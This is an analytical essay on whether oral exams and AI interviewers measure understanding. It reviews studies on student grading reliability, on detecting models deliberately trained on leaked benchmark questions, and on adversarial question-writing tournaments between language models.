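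The Bar-Ilan study shows most clearly that an oral exam can be graded consistently and still be unreliable. When the AI graded the same transcripts again, its two sets of scores were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98. But when 212 students took a second exam, typically three weeks later, the correlation between their two marks was only 0.31. The exams covered different programs, so some of this variation reflects real differences in what students understood. The correlation was similar with human examiners, at 0.34 between the two short orals in the course with 628 students.

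Averaging more exams would make the scores more reliable. If we treat Sarne and colleagues' 0.31 as the reliability of one exam, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that each student would need nine exams to reach 0.80. These would cost about $12 in AI fees and take nearly two and a half hours per student.

Oral marks at Bar-Ilan were not clearly related to the quality of the submitted program (correlation −0.07), but they correlated with students' grades in the rest of their degree (0.42). Because students were allowed to use AI to write the programs, this result supports questioning them about their work. As in New York, it does not necessarily support adapting the questions to their answers. Students who typed more got higher marks, and controlling for how much they typed reduced the correlation with grades to 0.35.

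None of the three projects compared its AI examiner with human examiners in a controlled, blinded study. In New York, the instructor and a teaching assistant graded all 36 exams in the first cohort, but the instructor accepted most of the stricter AI scores after reading the models' reasons, so this was not an independent check. Ipeirotis and Rizakos cite a field experiment on job interviews with 70,000 applicants, in which AI interviewers led to 12% more job offers and better retention than human interviewers. This result is encouraging about AI's ability to conduct interviews, but job offers don't measure understanding.

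An AI examiner can also make the same mistake with many students. At Bar-Ilan, a separate AI reviewer graded the quality of the programs, and its scores barely changed when it graded them again. But in one exercise it wrongly took points off 148 of 216 students for a fault in a file that the course staff had supplied. Thirteen students appealed, and the staff corrected the marks of everyone affected.

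## Can an AI interviewer tell memorization from learning?

To find out whether an interview detects memorization, researchers need a model that they know has memorized the answers. They can make one by training a copy of a model on a test's questions and answers. A second copy, trained in the same way but without the test, serves as a control. The first copy will score higher on the test, but if the interview works, the two should do equally well in it.

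At least three groups tried this with AI interviewers in 2024 and 2025, and each time most or all of the advantage disappeared. But all three also gave the candidates new questions, and the new questions alone could have produced that result.

### Five rounds about one question

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *KIEval*, built an early AI interviewer from two language models, an interactor that asks the questions and an evaluator that marks the answers. GPT-4 played both roles. The model under test is the candidate. An interview works as follows:

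1. The candidate answers a multiple-choice question from a public benchmark.
2. The interactor reads the question and the answer, and asks something that challenges the candidate's reasoning.
3. The candidate replies. The evaluator marks the reply from 1 to 4 for accuracy, logic, relevance, coherence and conciseness, and gives an overall mark.
4. The interactor reads the conversation so far and asks the next question, for up to five rounds.
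5. The evaluator can end the conversation early, for instance if the candidate goes off topic or repeats itself.

The interview score is a weighted average of the marks, in which early rounds count for more. If *sᵢ* is the mark in round *i* and *n* is the number of rounds,

score = (s₁w₁ + … + sₙwₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ), where wᵢ = exp(−i/n)

In a five-round interview, the first round makes up 29% of the score and the last makes up 13%. Yu and colleagues report the score out of 100. They used only benchmark questions that GPT-4 could answer correctly, since an evaluator can't reliably mark answers to questions it gets wrong.

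The cheating experiment used three copies of Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. All three were trained to chat on the same set of conversations. The first had no other added training. The second was also trained on the test questions and answers from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, during the chat training, and the third was trained on them at an earlier stage. The table also includes the official chat version of the model.

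| Model | Accuracy on ARC | Interview score | Accuracy mark | Relevance mark | Coherence mark | Conciseness mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest copy | 52.8 | 66.3 | 61.7 | 84.4 | 69.2 | 70.6 |
| Cheat (chat training) | 69.8 | 56.1 | 52.8 | 72.8 | 60.2 | 57.7 |
| Cheat (earlier training) | 76.8 | 51.2 | 50.8 | 65.6 | 54.5 | 49.0 |
| Official chat version | 57.8 | 77.9 | 75.3 | 90.1 | 80.2 | 74.0 |

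The two models trained on the fixed test ranked first on it and last in the interview. Yu and colleagues conclude that the training made the models memorize the test without gaining knowledge they could use elsewhere.

The cheating models stand out because they combine a high test score with a low interview score. The model that cheated during chat training had 69.8% accuracy on ARC but an interview score of only 56. A straight line fitted to the ARC results of the study's seven ordinary chat models predicts an interview score of about 80 at that accuracy. A rival method, which checks how easily a model predicts the test's own text, barely detected this model. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.54 for it and 0.89 for the other cheating model.

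### Why did the interview score fall?

If the cheating models had only memorized some answers, they would still have had as much science knowledge as the honest copy, and their interview scores should have stayed about the same. Instead, the scores fell by 10 and 15 points, so the extra training must have damaged something.

The cheating seems to have damaged the models' ability to hold a conversation. Their marks fell by 13 and 22 points for conciseness and by 12 and 19 for relevance, but only by 9 and 11 for accuracy. The cheating models also tended to drift off topic or keep repeating a mistake, which ended their interviews early. Drilling a model on short answers to multiple-choice questions might well make it worse at conversation, regardless of what it knows.

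The official chat version supports this reading. It has the same underlying model as the uncontaminated copy and scored only 5 points higher on ARC, but almost 12 points higher in the interview. As far as anyone knows, neither model was trained on the test, so better conversational training may raise the interview score by about as much as training on the test lowers it.

Another of Yu and colleagues' experiments supports the same conclusion. They trained a model on the prompts from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversation tasks, together with GPT-4's answers. No ARC answers had leaked, so its accuracy on ARC stayed at about 52%, as expected, but its interview score still fell from 62.6 to 57.5. This drop may be partly noise. The honest copy scored 66.3 in one experiment and 62.6 in the other, and the official chat version scored 77.9 in one table and 74.4 in another. Differences of about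 four points therefore mean little, but the drops of 10 and 15 points are too large to dismiss as noise.

A simple check would have been to interview the cheating models about a subject whose test had not leaked. If their scores fell just as much there, the cause would be that they had become worse at conversation rather than that they had memorized science answers. Yu and colleagues could also have compared the models on factual accuracy alone, by having the evaluator check each claim against a reference answer.

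The problem matters when nobody knows whether a model has memorized the test. Yu and colleagues suspected that Yi-6B, a public model, had memorized a Chinese exam benchmark, because it got 71.5% where GPT-3.5 got 50.8%, but scored only 55.6 in the interview against GPT-3.5's 83.3. Yi-6B may instead have learned the material but discussed it poorly, and the two scores can't distinguish these explanations.

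The scores also depend on the evaluator. When Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4 as evaluator, the official chat version's score rose from 74.4 to 91.0, so no fixed score can serve as a threshold for understanding. The two evaluators' scores were still correlated at 0.82, and the interview marks correlated at 0.81 with marks from three of the paper's authors. This is good evidence that GPT-4 judges the quality of an answer much as people do, but it doesn't show that a model that answers poorly has memorized the test.

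### Rewriting the question before the interview

In *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024; published at a conference in 2025), the interviewer rewrites a benchmark question before the interview, gives feedback when the candidate answers wrongly, and asks a follow-up at the end. Testers can switch each of these on or off separately, which makes it easier to see what each one does.

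For maths problems, rewriting usually means replacing a number with a letter. In one problem, a two-pound cake needs 1.5 cups of flour, and the candidate has to work out how much two five-pound cakes need, which is 7.5 cups. In the rewritten version the first cake needs *y* cups, so the answer is 5*y*, and a candidate that has memorized "7.5" gets it wrong.

Kim and colleagues trained two small open models, OLMoE and Zephyr, on several mixtures of data. Some mixtures included the test questions from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and others contained only legitimate practice material. The interviewer was GPT-4o.

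| Training data | OLMoE, original questions | OLMoE, rewritten | Zephyr, original questions | Zephyr, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH training set | 10% | 5% | 10% | 1% |
| MATH training set and other maths | 7% | 5% | 8% | 4% |
| Other maths only | 7% | 6% | 6% | 2% |
| MATH test set | 84% | 8% | 61% | 10% |
| MATH test and training sets | 77% | 15% | 64% | 17% |
| MATH test set and general instructions | 56% | 12% | 19% | 9% |
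| MATH test set and other maths | 75% | 10% | 42% | 8% |

OLMoE scored 84% on the questions it had been trained on, but only 8% after GPT-4o rewrote them. On average, the versions of OLMoE trained on the test questions led the versions that weren't by 65 points on the original questions and by 6 on the rewritten ones. For Zephyr, the lead shrank from 39 points to 9.

This is the clearest evidence of memorization in any of the three studies, and it doesn't depend on an interview. GPT-4o rewrote the questions before the candidate models had answered anything, and the comparison includes no hints or follow-ups. The evidence comes from altering the questions, which a tester could also do to repair a fixed test, giving every model the same rewritten list.

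*Hubble* (2025), a set of models trained with test items inserted on purpose, gives a similar result without an interviewer. The models did not apply what they had learned from an inserted sentence to its minimal pair, the same sentence with a small change. In another test, though, they got more than half of the answers right even on examples they had not seen, so exposure to test items may sometimes teach a model something about the task.

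That could also explain why Kim and colleagues' cheating models kept a small lead on the rewritten questions. The experiment doesn't show whether they learned some maths from the test set or remembered a solution and put the letter in the right place.

Rewriting also made the questions harder. The average score of the honest versions fell from 8% to 5% for OLMoE and from 8% to 2% for Zephyr. Some rewritten questions were probably faulty, since human checkers accepted only 89.5% of a sample of 105. The honest models' scores were also so low that differences in real ability would have been hard to see. The experiment shows that altered questions bring a weak cheat's score down to near its true level, but not how well they would separate a strong cheat from a model that can solve competition problems.

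### What do hints and second attempts measure?

Kim and colleagues tried the rest of the interview on six models from 2024 and earlier that nobody had trained to cheat. When a model got a rewritten MATH problem wrong, GPT-4o gave it a hint without the answer and let it try again. The table gives the share of 500 problems that each model had solved after each attempt.

| Model | Original question | Rewritten, first attempt | After one hint | After two hints |
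|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.3% | 44.4% | 56.6% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 45.4% | 30.3% | 42.9% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.8% | 25.4% | 43.6% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2% | 12.8% | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 14.0% | 8.8% | 22.2% | 34.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.2% | 8.2% | 23.6% | 34.6% |

All six improved, by 17 to 30 points. The score can't go down, because a model that answers correctly doesn't have to try again. Part of the gain may therefore come from having three attempts instead of one. To measure what the hints add, a tester would need to give some models a second attempt without a hint.

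The hints also changed the ranking. Qwen2.5-Math led Llama 3.1 70B by 5 points at the first attempt but trailed it by 7 after two hints. Qwen was better at solving the problems alone, while Llama was better at using help. Both abilities are useful, but people who ask whether a model knows some maths normally mean only the first. Challen and Zilles had the same difficulty with their AI examiner of students, which gave too much credit for points its own questions had prompted.

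In one of the published conversations, GPT-4o had replaced four numbers in a problem with letters. Llama 3.1 70B first guessed wrongly. When it finally got the problem right, it said it had been helped by "using the exact values of 104, 468, 144, and 2006", which do not appear in the rewritten question. The printed conversation doesn't show whether GPT-4o supplied these values or Llama remembered them from the original problem. If GPT-4o supplied them, the later attempts were at the original question, and a candidate that had memorized the answer could have recalled it.

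Hints also made the results less repeatable on hard problems. Kim and colleagues ran the interviews five times in each setting. On DepthQA, a set of open science questions, the standard deviation between runs fell from 2.4 percentage points at the first attempt to 0.8 at the fifth. On MATH it rose from 3.6 to 7.0, and on the harder MATH problems from 5.3 to 13.3. At that level, the difference between the scores from two interviews of the same model has a standard deviation of about 19 points.

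Some of this increase is expected, because a percentage of correct answers varies least when it is close to 0, and hints moved the scores away from 0. A rise from 10% to 50% correct would increase the standard deviation by a factor of 1.7, but on the hard problems it increased by a factor of 2.5, so differences between the hints probably also contributed. Kim and colleagues call the method robust if hard problems are left out, but strong models can score almost the same on easy ones.

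### Did the follow-ups catch anything?

GPT-4o asked a follow-up question after each problem. If the candidate had solved a MATH problem, Kim and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to ask about the solution to find out whether the candidate understood it or had memorized it. If the candidate had failed, GPT-4o asked a clarifying question about the mistake.

The models answered between 82% and 99% of the follow-ups correctly after solving a problem, but only 7% to 56% after failing one. This gap doesn't establish that the follow-ups measure understanding, because the models got different kinds of questions after a success than after a failure, and explaining a correct solution may be much easier than correcting a misunderstanding. The gap was far smaller on a second set of reasoning problems. GPT-4o answered 96% of the follow-ups correctly after a success and 82% after a failure, while DeepSeek-Math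 answered 42% and 41%.

DepthQA is a better comparison because the interviewer asks for a missing fact whether or not the first answer was good. Five of the six models did worse on the follow-up after a poor first answer than after a good one. This suggests that the follow-ups measure something related to the first question, but the rates after failures are noisy because most first answers counted as successes.

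None of this tests whether follow-up questions can expose memorization. To test that, Kim and colleagues would have needed to ask their follow-up questions to the models that had trained on the test, but their cheating experiment compares only original and rewritten questions.

The conversation about the four missing numbers shows how a live examiner can miss a good opportunity. The problem comes down to three equations:

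ab = 52, ac = 234, bc = 72

GPT-4o prompted Llama to explain how to solve them. Llama divided the second equation by the first and wrote that c/b = 9/4, although 234/52 is 9/2. It then got b² = 32 and wrote that b = √32 = 4. The correct ratio gives b² = 16, so 4 is the right value of *b*, but it doesn't follow from Llama's working. Llama seems to have written down the value from its earlier solution to the problem instead of the one it had just calculated.

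Adapting to an answer helps only if the examiner understands what is wrong with it. An attentive examiner would have asked how √32 could be 4, but GPT-4o criticized Llama for multiplying *b* by 2, which Llama had not done. Llama apologized and repeated the same faulty steps. In a human check of 162 pieces of GPT-4o's feedback, 85.8% were acceptable, so most were better than this. With Llama 3.1 8B as interviewer, 58.1% were acceptable.

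### Questions matched to the candidate's level

*JudgeAgent*, the interviewer that chooses between easy, medium and hard questions, came a year later. It starts with a batch of three benchmark questions, then retrieves texts on related topics and writes up to three new questions from them, one at a time.

A right answer earns 1 point on an easy question, 1.5 on a medium one and 2 on a hard one. Questions with no difficulty label count as medium. The next question is easy if the average score per question is 0.5 or less, medium if it is above 0.5 but no more than 1, and hard if it is above 1. A candidate that gets all three opening questions right has an average of 1.5 and receives a hard question. If it gets that one wrong, the average drops to 4.5/4, or 1.125, and the next question is hard again. After another mistake, the average falls to 4.5/5, or 0.9, and the next question is medium.

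This is a simple form of computerized adaptive testing, except that a language model writes the questions and nobody has calibrated them. The interviewer chooses the background texts based on the opening questions and uses the candidate's answers only to set the difficulty, so it does not follow up on what the candidate said. A tester could achieve the same by preparing an easy, a medium and a hard question for each round.

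The cheating experiment used three small models and two benchmarks, MedQA and MultiHop-RAG. MedQA contains questions from medical licensing exams, and MultiHop-RAG's questions require combining facts from several news articles. The table shows how many percentage points training on the benchmark raised the models' scores on the leaked questions and on the interviewer's new ones.

| Model | MultiHop-RAG, leaked | MultiHop-RAG, new | MedQA, leaked | MedQA, new |
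|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | +39.7 | +0.7 to +1.3 | +20.4 | −4.4 to −1.9 |
| Mistral 7B | +32.7 | −6.0 to −4.6 | +4.8 | −6.8 to −5.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +42.6 | +3.3 to +6.0 | +8.3 | 0.0 to +0.3 |

Large gains on the leaked questions became small gains or losses on the new ones. *JudgeAgent* reasonably presents this as resistance to contamination, but the use of new questions alone could explain the whole result.

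The matched difficulty makes the result harder to interpret. Llama got 88% of the leaked questions right after training on MultiHop-RAG, compared with 49% before. If its answers were independent, it would get all three opening questions right in about 69% of batches after training and about 12% before. So if each model received its own questions, the trained model would have faced hard ones much more often. Equal accuracy on harder questions would mean that the trained model did better, and a lower score on MedQA wouldn't necessarily mean that it had become worse at medicine. Item response theory was designed for this problem, but the comparison uses plain accuracy.

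*JudgeAgent* also measures how much worse the interviewer does when parts of it are removed. After each interview, the interviewer writes advice for the candidate, and the candidate then answers the opening questions again. The table shows how many percentage points the candidates gained from the advice.

| Version of the interviewer | GLM4-Flash | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 12.7 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
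| Without matched difficulty | 9.6 | 7.0 | 4.2 |
| With background texts picked at random | 8.5 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Without any new questions | 6.4 | 4.9 | 1.3 |

Removing the new questions caused a drop of 2.6 to 6.3 points, while removing only the difficulty matching caused a drop of 0.4 to 3.1. For all three candidates, keeping the new questions on a related topic mattered more than matching their difficulty.

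This measures how useful the advice is, though, not how accurately the interview describes the candidate. The interviewer is also given the correct answers when it writes the advice, and is told to make sure the candidate gets the same questions right next time, so some of the advice may give the answers away. The advice can't consist only of leaked answers, because advice written for one question also helped with others on the same topic. On those other questions, GLM4-Flash gained 7.1 points and GPT-4.1 gained 5.6, compared with 9.1 and 6.9 on the original questions.

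### Which ingredient did the work?

The three cheating experiments used different ingredients:

| Ingredient | Yu and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | *JudgeAgent* |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or rewritten questions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Follow-ups on the content of answers | Yes | No | No |
| Difficulty matched to the candidate | No | No | Yes |
| Hints | No | No | No |

The cheating models lost most or all of their advantage in all three experiments, and new questions are the only feature the experiments share. Kim and colleagues' experiment used only new questions, and they removed about nine tenths of OLMoE's advantage and three quarters of Zephyr's. Follow-ups and matched difficulty may still help, but these experiments provide no evidence that they do. The cheating models were also small and are now old, the most recent being Qwen2.5 7B. New questions might not be enough to expose a much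 stronger model, which might memorize explanations as well as answers, or recognize a rewritten problem.

A comparison of adaptive follow-ups with an equal number of fixed ones is missing. Kim and colleagues come closest for AI candidates in an experiment with MT-Bench, which has 80 tasks, each with two questions written in advance. They gave six models the usual first question, then either the usual second question or one that GPT-4o wrote after reading the first answer. The table shows the average marks out of 10 for the second answer.

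| Model | Fixed second question | GPT-4o's second question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.30 | 8.52 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.08 | 8.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.58 | 7.75 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.54 | 8.18 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 5.56 | 5.71 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 2.73 | 4.90 |

Every model scored higher when the follow-up question was adaptive, and the ranking barely changed. Higher scores don't make a test better or worse, and GPT-4o may just have asked easier questions. But the experiment does show that a fixed follow-up can make no sense after a bad first answer. One task asks for four headlines and then for changes to the second one, but DeepSeek-Math answered the first part with irrelevant computer code, so there was no second headline to change. An interviewer that has read the answer can avoid such questions.

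However, many of GPT-4o's second questions did not depend on the first answer. Kim and colleagues classified 26 of the 80 it asked GPT-4o, and 36 of the 80 it asked Qwen, as independent of the previous answer. A fixed test could have included these. But 27 of MT-Bench's fixed questions referred to the previous answer, so a fixed follow-up can also respond to an answer in a general way.

Asking judges which interview they prefer won't show whether an AI interviewer can tell memorization from learning either, because an interview can be more responsive without yielding more information. Five judges compared *SparkMe* (2026), an AI system for interviewing people, with a rival system that they described as following a set sequence. All five found SparkMe more responsive and four thought it probed better, but they also noted that SparkMe's questions were sometimes long or leading.

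### A control worth copying

In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, the study of 26 people described near the beginning, the same people answered both adaptive and fixed follow-ups, a control that the AI studies lack. An AI interviewer asked everyone about the same ten areas of life, then asked three to five questions tailored to their answers. The participants also answered four fixed follow-ups, on topics such as a rule they lived by and a time they broke it. Before analysing the data, the researchers chose the comparison between the two sets of follow-ups as their main one.

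With either set, a language model correctly predicted about 40% of people's choices in 25 dilemmas. Across all 46 participants in the wider study, predicting the most common choice was right 40.7% of the time, and a model given no information about the person was right 39.2% of the time. The interviews as a whole added almost nothing to accuracy, so adaptive questions had no benefit to increase. The result would be much stronger evidence against adaptive questioning if the interviews had helped and the two kinds of follow-up had helped equally.

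For the same reason, one positive result in the study should be interpreted cautiously. With the adaptive follow-ups, the model identified a person's self-reported personality type within two guesses 54% of the time, up from 33% with only the ten opening answers. Because this compares adaptive follow-ups with no follow-ups, four fixed questions might have helped as much.

The comparison had two other weaknesses. Fixed questions and their answers were typically shorter than adaptive ones (368 against 532 tokens, the units of text that language models process), and people answered the fixed questions last, after the dilemmas. Researchers testing AI models can avoid the order problem because they can save a conversation and repeatedly restart it from the same point.

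For AI candidates, the experiment could go like this:

1. Train an honest and a cheating copy of the same model, and check that both can hold a conversation equally well about a subject whose test has not leaked.
2. Give both copies the same opening question and save the conversation.
3. Continue it in three ways: with three adaptive follow-ups, with three new questions on the topic that someone wrote in advance, and with three follow-ups that the interviewer wrote for a different candidate.
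4. Have a grader who doesn't know which copy is which mark only whether each answer is correct.
5. Compare how often each set of answers identifies the cheating copy.

The second version, a fresh fixed test, is the baseline that adaptive questioning has to outperform. The third version shows whether follow-ups help because they are tailored to this candidate or only because an AI interviewer writes good questions.

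Suppose the fixed questions lead to the right verdict in 80% of conversations and the adaptive ones in 85%. Researchers would need about 900 conversations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Yu and colleagues paid about $27 for 200 five-round interviews, and at that price 1,800 would cost about $240. Training several pairs of models would cost more, but researchers would need them because even 900 conversations with a single pair would show little about how the method works on others.

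## Do questioners that pursue failures find real gaps?

In adversarial questioning, the examiner tries to make the candidate fail. This finds mistakes efficiently, because the examiner can drop subjects the candidate handles well and return to its weak ones. But not every mistake shows a gap in understanding. The candidate may have slipped, the question may be ambiguous, or the examiner's own answer may be wrong. Even a real gap may matter little if it rarely comes up in use.

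### Writing questions to fool a model

Before language models could search for another model's failures, researchers paid people to do it. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Each writer received a passage and one of these labels, and had to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would misjudge. Writers saw the model's prediction immediately and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. Other people then checked the apparent errors.

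One passage explained that people use melee weapons in hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons. A writer wrote the statement "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", and the model labeled it definitely correct. The error looks obvious, yet one of the three people who checked it chose "neither". Over three rounds, the models disagreed with the writer on 18.5% of statements, but the checkers confirmed an error on only 9.5%, so about half of the apparent failures were not confirmed.

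The test set for each round contains only confirmed errors. The table shows how BERT and RoBERTa, two models of the time, scored on an ordinary test and on two of these sets. Both models had the same ordinary training data. Guessing would score 33%.

| Test | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, an ordinary inference test | 91.3% | 92.6% |
| Round 1, written to fool BERT | 0.0% | 47.6% |
| Round 3, written to fool RoBERTa models | 28.8% | 22.1% |

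BERT scored zero because of how the test was made, so the score doesn't measure how often BERT is wrong. The writers were trying to fool BERT, but only 18.3% of their first-round statements produced a confirmed error.

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned the method into a public platform, *Dynabench*, with four tasks, including question answering and hate speech detection. They argue that a model's worst case matters more than its average if people will rely on it in critical systems. Depending on the task, 33% to 44% of the collected examples were confirmed errors. The rate for inference was 33%, over three times the 9.5% that Nie and colleagues reported, although their dataset supplied nearly all of the inference examples. The two teams presumably counted attempts differently, which is a reason not to compare such rates across studies.

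### A test made from one model's mistakes

*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) argues that tests of this kind give a skewed picture of ability. Suppose that models A and B each fail 10% of all questions, but their failures are unrelated. On a test made only of A's failures, A scores 0% and B scores 90%, although the two are equally good. A developer could therefore top the ranking with a model that is "different without being better". The test also omits every skill that A has mastered, so nobody would notice if B lacked one. The scores of BERT and RoBERTa fit this objection well. The gap between them was 1.3 points on the ordinary test, but it grew to 47.6 points in one round and reversed in another.

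Phang, Chen and colleagues, including Bowman, tested the objection with 18 models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They took four ordinary tests and removed the questions that were easy for one model, then repeated this with each of the other models. The stronger the model used for filtering, the lower almost all the models scored on the remaining questions. Most models scored 80% to 90% on one full inference test, but none scored above 45% after it was filtered with the strongest model.

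The models' ranking changed with the filter, and all but the weakest models fell several places on tests they had filtered themselves. Phang and colleagues point out that some reshuffling is expected when every score lies between 35% and 45%. More worryingly, stronger filters left more questions on which the original human labellers had disagreed, so some of the "hardest" questions may have had no clear answer.

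Kiela and colleagues replied to most of these objections. They said testers can use several different models as targets, so that the questions don't depend on one model's quirks. Testers can also keep questions from earlier rounds and any good fixed tests, and add ordinary examples to measure the average case as well as the worst. Kiela and colleagues conceded that nobody can include future models among the targets. Using several targets also doesn't solve the problem of ambiguous questions, because Phang and colleagues found such questions with every strong filter. Adding ordinary examples is the most convincing suggestion, but in making it Kiela and colleagues largely accept the objection, since it means that adversarial questions need a representative test beside them.

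Bowman and Dahl were more favourable to adversarial competitions, in which testers compare several systems by how hard it is to find valid questions that each one gets wrong, so no single model is the target.

### Ten models question one another

Chen, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *LivingArena*, ran something close to such a competition, with ten models as both questioners and candidates. In each of the 45 possible pairs, each model questioned the other in four games of ten rounds, which makes 3,600 rounds in all. A round works as follows:

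1. The questioner sees its earlier questions in that game, the candidate's answers and whether they were right. It writes a new question, a reference answer and a procedure for checking the answer.
2. Three models that do not compete (Kimi K2.6, MiniMax M2.7 and GLM-5.2) vet the question. If any of them rejects it, the questioner loses a point and the candidate never sees it.
3. Otherwise the candidate answers, and the three judges decide by majority whether the answer matches the reference.
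4. A right answer earns the candidate a point. A wrong one earns the questioner up to a point.

In the first eight rounds, each question must belong to one of six domains, such as mathematics, natural science or logic. The third success in a domain earns half a point and later ones earn a fifth of a point, which discourages questioners from repeatedly targeting a single weakness. The last two rounds have no such limits.

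| Model | Right answers as candidate | Own questions that found a failure | Own questions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.6% | 23.1% | 9.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.6% | 5.3% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 20.0% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.3% | 7.8% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.0% | 17.2% | 10.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 4.4% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.1% | 3.3% | 20.8% |
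| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.7% | 8.6% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.6% | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 64.7% | 3.1% | 20.8% |

On average, 10% of the questions found a failure and the judges rejected 16%. For seven of the ten models, the judges rejected more questions than found failures. Models that answered well did not always write valid questions. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 91.3% of questions correctly, but the judges rejected 30.0% of the questions it wrote, the highest rate of any model. In some rejected questions, the calculation contradicted the reference answer. In others, the output of a piece of code depended on a software version that the question didn't specify. Sometimes the questioner found a flaw while checking its work and corrected the reasoning but not the question.

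### Do the failures come back?

Chen and colleagues checked whether questioners follow up on failures, and whether a candidate that fails in a domain fails there again. For the second check, they used the first two games between each questioner and candidate to find domains where the candidate failed, and the last two games to test those domains with new questions.

| What happened next | After a failure | Comparison without a failure |
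|---|---|---|
| The next question stayed in the same domain | 20.2% | 4.0% |
| The candidate failed a new question from the same questioner | 31.4% | 7.1% |
| The candidate failed a new question from a different questioner | 18.3% | 3.6% |

Questioners pursued failures less than the first row suggests. With six domains, a questioner choosing at random would stay in the same one about 17% of the time, so staying 20.2% of the time after a failure is only a little more than chance. Most of the contrast comes from questioners leaving a domain after a right answer, as their instructions encouraged. When Chen and colleagues removed the advice to attack weaknesses, questioners stayed after a failure 35.6% of the time, compared with 24.7% in a run with the advice, and found about as many failures (8.0% of questions, compared with 7.4%).

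The last row is the best evidence that the gaps are real. When one questioner defeats a candidate twice in mathematics, the cause may be the questioner. It may have reused a trick, worded both questions confusingly, or made the same mistake in both reference answers. A different questioner is less likely to repeat these faults, and because every game starts with an empty history, it has no record of the candidate's earlier failures in mathematics. If the candidate fails again, the cause is more likely to be the candidate. The rate is lower than with the same questioner, which suggests that some of the repeated failures depended on the questioner.

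But a candidate can fail repeatedly in a domain without being especially weak there. Weak candidates fail more often in every domain, so most domains with an earlier failure will be theirs. As a rough calculation, suppose that none of the ten models has a particularly weak domain, so each fails at its overall tournament error rate in all of them, and that the first two games include about three questions per domain. A model would then fail 22% of the time in domains where it had failed earlier, and 8% of the time in the others.

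General ability alone would therefore make failures almost three times as common in the domains with an earlier failure. The actual ratios were 4.4 with the same questioner and 5.1 with a different one, so something else probably contributed. Some domains may be harder for every model, which could explain part of the difference. When Chen and colleagues ran separate tournaments for each domain, candidates got 98.3% of questions right in the humanities and social sciences but only 83.8% in mathematics. They report no adjustment for general ability or domain difficulty. A stricter comparison would test whether a model fails more often in one domain than expected from its results in other domains and other models' results in that one.

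The two least accurate candidates, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ran with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum, while the other eight ran with it set to medium or high. The two models' repeated failures may be due to these settings rather than to gaps in understanding.

### How far can the questions be trusted?

No experts systematically checked the questions or the grades, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that all three judges could share an error. If the judges had the same misconception as the questioners, a candidate that answered correctly would appear to have a gap, and the same false gap would appear whenever the subject came up again. Using a different questioner does not prevent this, because the same three judges vetted and graded every question.

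The judges also limit how hard the questions can be. They were told to reject a question when in doubt, and one vote was enough to reject it. MiniMax M2.7 came 15th of 18 models in a larger tournament that Chen and colleagues ran. If a judge of that strength can't follow a sound but difficult question, the question may never reach the candidate, and gaps that only such questions would expose may stay hidden.

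The tournament's overall ranking, which combines answering and questioning, correlates only weakly (0.314) with the ranking from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because the tournament also measures skill in writing questions. Their results don't support that explanation, since a ranking by right answers alone correlates even less with MMLU-Pro (0.03). But the comparison covers only six models, all scoring between 85% and 94% on MMLU-Pro, and leaving out one of them, DeepSeek V4 Flash, would raise the correlation from 0.314 to 0.60. The low correlation is therefore weak evidence either that the tournament measures something different or that it measures ability badly.

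### Does seeing the earlier answers help?

Chen and colleagues always gave the questioner the full record of questions and answers, even in the version without strategic advice. The tournament therefore can't show whether the questioners found more failures by adapting to the candidate than they would have found without seeing any answers.

One of their comparisons, though, suggests that letting questioners pursue a failure into its domain gained nothing, perhaps because the scoring rewarded breadth. In the run where questioners chose their own domains, they could return to a weak domain whenever they liked, and they found failures with 7.4% of their questions. In the six tournaments with an assigned domain, the average was 7.3%. Questioners could still adapt within the assigned domain, so this doesn't rule out a benefit from seeing the answers.

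Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025), in *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, did include a condition in which models had no information about earlier rounds. In their game, each model writes short Python programs and the others predict the output from four options. Running the program gives the right answer, so the game needs no judges. Four models played it under five conditions, ranging from no information to a full record of every question and every model's score. The ranking hardly changed between conditions. When the models could see scores, they adjusted the difficulty of their questions somewhat, but they did not exploit their opponents' weaknesses much.

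This is evidence about ranking models, which requires less than finding gaps. Two questioners could produce the same ranking even if one found each model's weaknesses and the other asked good general questions. Each question also went to all the opponents at once, which left less room to tailor it to any one of them. Gould and colleagues add that their prompts may have failed to bring out the behaviour they wanted, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

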